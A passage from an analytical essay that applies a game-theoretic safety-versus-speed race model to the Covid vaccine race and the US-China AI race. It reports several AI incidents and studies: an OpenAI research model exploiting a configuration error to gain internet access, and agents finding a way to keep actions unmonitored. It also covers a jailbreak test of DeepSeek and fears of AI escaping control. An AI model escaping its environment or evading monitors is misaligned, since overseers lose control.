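Widespread infection also helped, because Pfizer's trial could end once about 160 participants had caught Covid-19. It finished with 170 cases, 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group, so the vaccine prevented about 95% of cases. If the virus had been a tenth as common, the trial would have needed ten times as many people or ten times as long.

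Democracies did lower some of their usual standards. The FDA gave vaccines emergency authorisation after a typical follow-up of two months, instead of the usual minimum of six. In March it had also given in to pressure and authorised hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that Trump had praised, to treat Covid-19. It withdrew that authorisation in June because the drug was unlikely to work. With vaccines, however, the reduction in safety was small and the spending was enormous. In the race model, this corresponds to a large rise in capability with a slight fall in the safety level.

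Russia's gamble seems to have succeeded, if the published results are right. In February 2021 an interim report on about 22,000 people in the vaccine's phase 3 trial put its effectiveness at 91.6%, though outside scientists complained of inconsistencies and asked to see the data. But a good outcome does not make the August 2020 decision safe, since nobody knew then how the trial would end.

Early registration also gained Russia very little time. Moscow opened its mass vaccination centres on 5 December, three days before Britain gave its first dose outside a trial. Until then, Russia had vaccinated relatively few people outside its trials. The early registration was largely a public relations victory, as the name Sputnik suggests. Russia looks less reckless than the date in the table implies, because most of its citizens had to wait about as long as people in Britain.

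Critics can argue that the democracies were too cautious. More than 1,000 Americans a day were dying of Covid-19 in November 2020. Starting to vaccinate 11 days earlier would have saved some lives, though far fewer than 11,000, because supplies were small and protection took weeks to develop. "Caution" is also ambiguous here, since being careful about side effects by delaying the vaccine meant accepting more deaths from the disease.

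Safety also had an advantage in this race that it would not have in a race for a bomb, because a vaccine is useless if people don't trust it enough to take it. In surveys by the Pew Research Center, the share of Americans who said they would take a Covid-19 vaccine fell from 72% in May 2020 to 51% in September, as fears grew that politicians would rush it. The companies' promise was partly a response to these fears. Russia had a vaccine first, but by the end of June 2021 only about 16% of its people had received a dose, compared with more than half of Americans. Many Russians distrusted the vaccine and the government that promoted it. In the model, every unit of safety reduces speed by one unit, but a vaccine developer who skips a trial may end up protecting people later than one who runs it.

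### When a democracy need not follow

Low enmity and private danger can both keep a democracy careful in the model, and they work best together. If disasters are private and a rival recovers from its own accidents, the best response of a democracy with a disaster value of 0 is

s = 1 / (m × P_j) + 1 − η,

where P_j is the rival's chance of winning. Since P_j cannot be more than 1, the first term is at least 1 / m. A democracy whose enmity is 1 / m or less therefore chooses full safety no matter what its rival does. With decisiveness (m) at 10, this means an enmity of 0.1 or less.

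The table shows the result for two equally capable states. The autocracy has an enmity of 0.5 and a disaster value of 0.25, and only the democracy's enmity varies. The two states' enmities can differ here, unlike in the game of Emery-Xu and colleagues, because these cases seem to require it.

| Kind of disaster | Democracy's enmity | Democracy's safety level | Autocracy's safety level |
|---|---|---|---|
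| Shared | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Shared | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Private | 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Private | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

In the bottom row, the autocracy wins about four times in five, and the democracy loses little when it does. The vaccine race was fairly close to this case. Side effects would mostly have harmed the country that approved the vaccine, and a safe Russian vaccine would have benefited the rest of the world. The nuclear-powered missile also fits, because the United States would have lost little by letting another country have one.

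Smallpox does not fit the bottom row, because a leak would have threatened everyone. According to the second row, a democracy that stayed in such a race would have made its work much less safe, even if it hardly cared about losing. The United States avoided this by leaving the race, an option the game does not include.

Leaving the race can make sense once the game includes the cost of a programme. In the second row, the democracy expects 0.54 from racing. If it leaves but the autocracy doesn't believe it and stays at 0.55, the democracy gets 0.50. Racing is better by only 0.04, so the democracy should leave if a programme would cost it more than 4% of what winning is worth. When the democracy's enmity is 0.5, as in the first row, the cost would have to exceed 8%. A state can therefore sensibly abandon a weapon it doesn't much want even when its rival carries on as before. Nixon did roughly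 this, and such a decision doesn't require any special fear of accidents.

The vaccine race also involved regulators, which are missing from a model where a single ruler chooses the safety level. A regulator can set a minimum that the ruler cannot lower. If the minimum is public, rivals can rely on it and need not worry that the government will secretly break its own promise to be careful. A regulator's independence is a matter of degree, since the US president appoints and can dismiss the head of the FDA. In October 2020, the FDA was independent enough to stop a president who wanted a vaccine before the election.

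Regulators of this kind are more common in democracies, but they rarely have authority over weapons. The Atomic Energy Commission, which developed Pluto's reactor, was also responsible for the safety of American reactors. The navy did not need anyone's permission to spray San Francisco, and the city's residents learned about it in 1976.

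## The United States and China in artificial intelligence

Private companies do most of the development work in AI, a role governments had with nuclear and biological weapons. The American and Chinese governments influence these companies through laws, contracts and control over computer chips. The race model's assumption about regime type would fit this rivalry if the Chinese side were less concerned about a disaster than the American side. By late 2026, company heads and officials had made strong statements about which country is reckless, but much of the evidence is about what each side publishes, which is a poor guide to how careful it is.

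### The case for a democratic lead

Some of the best-known arguments for a democratic lead come from people who build AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, argues that refusing to build powerful AI would either lose its benefits or leave it "in the hands of authoritarian powers", and that building it too fast would be reckless. He therefore wants companies to slow down without losing their lead. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he says a slowdown must not let China overtake. He also supports limits on selling China advanced chips and on *distillation*, the training of a cheaper model on a better one's answers.

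Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, made the military case for an American lead in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expects *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than people at almost every mental task, to let the countries that have it dominate those that don't. He also argues that a large lead would be safer, because the United States could use part of it to take precautions at the most dangerous stage, which it could not do with China close behind.

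These arguments concern different parts of the race model. The model treats fear of what China would do after winning as enmity. The wish for a lead large enough to allow caution concerns the gap in capability. Any leader could share that wish, because a leader's safety depends largely on how close and how careless the laggard is. Neither argument requires Chinese engineers or officials to be less careful than American ones. That claim concerns disaster values and needs its own evidence.

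In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities China would lead in, and how a small advantage in the best models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants.

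China's first reaction to Amodei's essay was hostile. NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* quotes the foreign ministry as saying that "fearmongering" and confrontation would disrupt the governance of AI. The state-backed Global Times called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that some countries invoke national security to keep technology from others, according to The Insider's *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации*, a Russian summary of a Washington Post report. Amodei may be sincere about safety, but a country that is behind can easily see the leader's calls for caution and tighter export controls as attempts to hold it back.

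### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions behind the case for racing to build superintelligence also imply that a race would threaten the survival of the states in it. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and care most about survival. For the advantage to be decisive, progress would have to be too sudden for rivals to keep up, and the technology would have to defeat even nuclear deterrents.

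One danger is war. A nuclear power that expects to lose its deterrent because of the leader's AI project has a reason to attack the project before it succeeds, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres and chip factories. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this: the rival might not understand what is at stake, the project might stay secret, or the rival might think that it can still win. They consider secrecy close to impossible at the scale required. A rival that thinks it can win must be close behind, which is when the leader has the least room for safety.

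Losing control of the system is another danger. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is, but they point out that a technology able to defeat the armies of superpowers would also threaten its maker if it escaped control. In the race model, the loss from a disaster, 1 − d, therefore rises with enmity. If both double, enmity from 0.5 to 1 and the loss from 1 to 2, effective enmity stays at 0.5. Higher stakes are thus a reason to take less care only if losing to the rival has become worse relative to a disaster.

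Even an AI system that stayed under control could harm a democracy, because whoever controlled it would gain power at home that courts and elections might be unable to check. Katzke and Futerman's argument implies that a democracy could win the race and stop being a democracy, a possibility the race model leaves out because it treats regime type as fixed.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China face a *trust dilemma*, in which each side would most like both to hold back and races only if it expects the other to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would most like to race alone, so it races whatever the other does. Inspections could be enough to prevent a race in a trust dilemma, and Katzke and Futerman expect them to work because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. The New Indian Express opinion article *Who gets to set AI's speed?*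 disputes this on the grounds that a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one that answers questions about recipes.

Katzke and Futerman's critique applies only to people who accept its assumptions. If AI spreads gradually through the economy, rivals can keep up, and a race would be less dangerous but less worth winning. They also treat the United States and China as equally afraid of disaster. They show why both might hold back, but not whether one would need more persuading.

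### Rules, ratings and attitudes

China checks generative AI more strictly before release than the United States does. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. By March 2025, 346 services had been registered. Under the accompanying technical standard, a model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it ought to refuse, and the first category of forbidden content is content that violates "core socialist values". The United States has no comparable federal requirement. A California law in force since January 2026 requires developers of the largest models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state, but they don't need permission to release a model.

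The Chinese rules show that the government will delay products to avoid a particular harm, mainly the loss of political control. A chatbot that refuses to discuss forbidden subjects may still help someone design a pathogen. The rules also do not cover systems that a laboratory uses only internally, although a superintelligence would probably exist inside a laboratory first. Vesti.bg's *Китай отговори*, a Bulgarian news report, says that China's leaders treat control at home and competition abroad as separate matters and remain unwilling to accept outside limits on development.

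American companies have published far more safety frameworks than Chinese companies have. These documents describe which abilities a company would consider dangerous and what it would do if a model had them. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems, counted twelve companies with such policies in 2025, most of them American and none Chinese. But 17 Chinese companies signed a shorter set of safety commitments in December 2024, and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory helped write a detailed framework in July 2025. Counting documents measures only what companies disclose, since a company can ignore a good policy it has published or take precautions that it never describes.

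The same problem affects the best-known ratings. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe, grades developers in its AI Safety Index. In December 2025 it gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The American companies xAI and Meta got a D, as did the Chinese companies Z.ai and DeepSeek, while Alibaba got a D−. Much of each grade depends on what a company publishes or tells the institute. In an earlier edition, the institute warned that voluntary disclosure is less common in Chinese business and that Chinese companies rely more on government rules. Even without adjusting for this, the grades of the best and worst American companies are further apart than those of the worst American companies and the Chinese ones.

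Direct tests of released models come closer to measuring conduct. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, published an evaluation of DeepSeek. When testers used a common *jailbreak*, a way of phrasing a request to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The department has an interest in promoting American AI, but the difference is so large that this interest probably doesn't explain all of it. DeepSeek also lets anyone download its models, and it can't fix or withdraw those copies later.

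That is fairly good evidence that one leading Chinese company took less care to prevent misuse. It is much weaker evidence about loss of control, where the worst publicly known incidents involve American systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. American companies have the most capable agents, so more can go wrong, and people outside the companies can find out about it. Chinese rules require companies to report serious cyber incidents to the authorities within hours, but the public may never hear of them. Comparing the two countries' known incidents therefore has the same problem as comparing an open country's known accidents with the Soviet Union's, which made the open country look worse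 than it was.

Surveys fit the assumption about regime type better. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites polls in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe, and 61% said that AI threatens humanity. In an Ipsos survey reported in Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, 83% of respondents in China expected AI products to do more good than harm, compared with 39% in the United States. These questions measure different things, since someone can expect AI to be useful and still fear a catastrophe. Chinese respondents in such surveys are also richer and more urban than the country's population, and may hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes.

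If American voters do fear AI more, their government has not yet adopted their caution, though they can elect people who share it. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, has called for an urgent pause in advanced development and a ban on superintelligence. Nobody in China's legislature could safely campaign against the government's AI policy.

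### Companies race one another

The race model has one decision-maker per state, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other American companies mostly compete with one another. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, blames the danger on this commercial race for customers and investors. He also points out that Amodei was winning that race when he proposed that everyone slow down.

Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn have modelled an AI race among companies. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita is not Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, who is known for the selectorate argument. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that each company in the model divides its resources between speed and safety. When more companies enter, each puts a larger share into speed, so the technology arrives earlier and a disaster becomes more likely.

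The game of Emery-Xu and colleagues gives the same result if it has more players. For n equal rivals who share any disaster, the best-response calculation gives

s = n / ((n − 1) × m × ε).

When decisiveness is 10 and effective enmity is 0.5, two rivals choose a safety level of 0.40, three choose 0.30 and six choose 0.24. A government that lets six companies race could therefore have a less careful programme than a government with one national laboratory, even if both feared disaster equally. Like the United States, China has several AI developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Huawei and Tencent, so competition probably reduces safety in both countries.

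The Chicago researchers also find that companies may keep racing even when they expect the race to leave them worse off. Suppose a company values winning safely at 10 and a catastrophe at -100. If it stays out, its rivals have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, so it expects to lose 20. If it enters, the chance of a catastrophe rises to 21%, but it gains a 30% chance of winning safely, so its expected loss falls to 18 and it enters. This could explain why some company heads warn about AI while investing billions in it. It could also explain why they ask for regulation, since a rule that binds everyone protects them from being overtaken.

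Two of their policy findings also matter for China. The first is that a company that can convincingly commit itself to caution leads its rivals to slow down too. The second is that restricting resources such as computing power can reduce safety when there are few companies, because a company with more resources may spend some of them on safety. If Chinese laboratories behave this way, American chip controls could make them slower and less careful.

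### Who would pay for a disaster

How much of the harm an AI company's owners would bear depends on the kind of disaster. The Indian Express reports Amodei's warning that, within six to twelve months, AI agents acting against their makers' wishes could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage through networks of hijacked computers. Most of that damage would fall on people outside the company responsible. A company worth $100 billion that caused $500 billion of damage could lose no more than its value, so its owners would bear at most a fifth of the harm. If they kept two fifths of the benefit of winning, their political bias, in Jackson and Morelli's sense, would be 2, enough to halve the safety level of two equal rivals.

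The owners of a Chinese company have the same limited exposure, but its managers may have more to fear personally. The government can close their business or imprison them without much of a trial, which would make them careful about whatever the government minds most. Vesti.bg reports that Chen, the security minister, listed threats to political security, ideological stability and critical infrastructure as the dangers of uncontrolled misuse of AI. An AI that escaped human control would also escape the Communist Party's control, so the party has its own reason to fear one. Soviet leaders similarly kept nuclear weapons away from their generals mainly to protect themselves.

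A leader's remaining time in office can also affect how careful he is. President Trump has about two years left, so a later disaster, or a later Chinese victory, would not remove him from power. Xi Jinping has no term limit and could still be in office when either happens. Under the earlier formula for a ruler's personal losses, Xi's longer time in office makes him more careful only if a disaster would threaten him sufficiently more than losing the race would, and nobody outside his circle knows whether it would.

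None of these differences in exposure would matter much in the extinction that many campaigners fear, which would spare neither presidents nor company owners.

### When self-interest favours a pause

In a preprint from May 2026, Roussel and colleagues ask when a purely self-interested state would choose to pause work on superintelligence. Their model has a leader and a laggard, each of which either races or pauses. A state that races has a safety level of 0.85, meaning a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, while a state that pauses has full safety. The pay-offs match those of Emery-Xu and colleagues, with a winner's advantage, W, in place of enmity. The one exception is that a catastrophe is worth −C to both states, where C can exceed 1.

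The letter C is therefore a disaster value with the sign reversed, and effective enmity becomes W / (1 + C). Roussel and colleagues describe the role of luck by an uncertainty σ (sigma), which equals 1 / m. If Q is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, a state pauses in response to a pausing rival when

C ≥ W × (1 − e^(−m·(1 − s))) × Q / (1 − s) − 1,

where s is 0.85. It pauses even though its rival races when

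C ≥ s × W × (e^(m·(1 − s)) − 1) × Q / (1 − s) − 1.

The laggard's Q is larger than the leader's because its rival is more likely to win, so a catastrophe would have to be worse for the laggard to pause. The table gives the lowest C at which each state pauses if the winner takes everything (W = 1) and m is 10.

| Lead | Leader, if the laggard pauses | Leader, if the laggard races | Laggard, if the leader pauses | Laggard, if the leader races |
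|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 13.4 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 1.4 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Between equally strong rivals, a mutual pause can last only if a catastrophe is worse than defeat by at least 1.6 times the value of winning. This threshold falls to 0.8 if W is 0.7, because losing is then easier to bear. The New Indian Express quotes Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI, wins", which amounts to setting W at its maximum.

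Roussel and colleagues give both states the same C and leave different beliefs about it to future work. But the thresholds still apply when the states' values of C differ, because each threshold depends only on the state's own preferences. One can compare each state's C with its own column. With a lead of 0.1, a careful state with a C of 5 and a less careful one with a C of 2 produce all four "worlds" Roussel and colleagues describe.

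| Leader's C | Laggard's C | What happens | Their name for it | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | Both pause | Safe Harmony | 0% |
| 2 | 5 | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | Trust | 0% or 15% |
| 5 | 2 | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Subversion | 9% |
| 2 | 2 | Both race | Preemption | 15% |

If the United States leads and is the more careful state, the two states end up in Subversion, where the laggard wins 62% of the time. If the less careful state leads, a mutual pause is possible. This agrees with the continuous game, in which a mixed race is safer when the less careful state leads.

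The New Indian Express places Amodei's essay in Subversion because he asks the leader to slow down and expects the laggard not to. The article argues that Subversion ends when the laggard comes to fear catastrophe more, not when its chip supply falls. The thresholds support this. If chip controls doubled the lead to 0.2, the C needed for the laggard to pause would rise from 2.8 to 3.6. The controls would still reduce the danger, because a laggard further behind is less likely to win. Its chance of winning would fall from 62% to 38%, and the chance of catastrophe from 9% to 6%.

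Roussel and colleagues think that a stable pause is becoming more likely because people increasingly fear AI. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which over 30,000 people signed; the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries signed that year; and the new safety institutes in Britain and the United States. They also cite President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. China signed the Bletchley Declaration, but most of the other evidence comes from the West and concerns the leader's C. If only the leader's C rises, the two states move from Preemption to Subversion, where the leader usually loses.

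The result also depends on the 15% risk assigned to racing, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of researchers whose answers vary widely. If the risk were 5%, two equal states would pause together only at a C of 2.9 or more. A state that "pauses" in this model keeps working, with full precautions, and can still win. Two of the team's seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a real moratorium, and the model does not show that one would be stable.

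### What the two sides gave up in 2026

In September an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and repaired the flaws they found. The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research separately found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed the faults that affected its safeguards in production. The Straits Times notes that METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes.

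So OpenAI was willing to lose time over a danger it had seen and could fix, even while its competitors carried on. But 11 days is about 3% of a year, and Amodei wants a slowdown that gains "an extra year or two" for safety research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed principles for an industry-wide law and listed voluntary steps by Anthropic. He says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for safety. The blog thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does this and sometimes doesn't, and that its example encourages others to race too.

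The White House has mostly resisted slowing AI development. Trump called fears about AI a "hoax" soon after Amodei's essay and has said he opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, although he said in November that "we have to be careful". His administration has relied on a voluntary accord with the companies. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that officials met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December to set dates for carrying it out. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal controls by the end of January 2027. Audits take some staff time, but neither step requires a company to delay a model that fails one.

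Talks between the United States and China have advanced further than September's angry exchanges suggested. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes candid and constructive discussions between officials before Xi visited Washington in September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" at the summit. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) says they also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release.

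A channel for communicating about AI incidents would barely slow either country, and sharing ways to test models sacrifices little unless the advice also helps the rival build them. Such measures, which resemble what RAND had recommended, are useful even between bitter rivals. But because they require so little sacrifice, agreeing to them is weak evidence of how much either government fears a disaster.

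At their next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own, as Bessent recounts in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Keeping this promise would make their armed forces somewhat slower, and an analyst quoted by VOA says the Chinese army wants AI precisely so that it can decide and act faster than its enemies. The two leaders put nothing about the agreement in writing. Trump said that both also favoured minimal safeguards for AI in general but, when asked what those were, said they had not gone into definitions, according to Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*. Days before the meeting, Washington had tightened its restrictions on the chips and technology that China can buy, which NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain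 Chip War* describes as a spiral that China wants to stop. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### The three questions applied to AI

It is still unclear whether China has accepted more danger than the United States. The test of DeepSeek suggests weaker precautions against misuse, but there is too little information from China to judge precautions against loss of control. China's government, unlike the American government so far, has shown that it will make companies wait for approval. The assumption that China has the higher disaster value is based more on the weak general case about democracies and autocracies than on evidence from AI.

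There are clearer signs that the United States has lowered its safety because of China. The Straits Times reports that Trump was reluctant to add guardrails in September because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Hegseth had already told the armed forces in a January memorandum to accept imperfect alignment for the sake of speed. Both men were worried about being overtaken, whether or not they believed Chinese developers were careless. As with the fear of a German bomb, enmity explains these decisions without any difference in disaster values. An American company's nearest competitor is usually another American company, so the companies would feel much of the same pressure if China left the race.

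Amodei and the Chicago researchers worry most about a superintelligence escaping control, which would threaten every country. Smaller accidents can cross borders too, because hijacked computers can be anywhere. AI is therefore closer to the Soviet work on smallpox than to the anthrax at Sverdlovsk, so American officials' beliefs about Chinese precautions matter a great deal. Mistaken beliefs are hard to correct while Chinese laboratories reveal so little. Regular exchanges about incidents and testing could help correct them, even if the two countries never agree to limit the speed of development.
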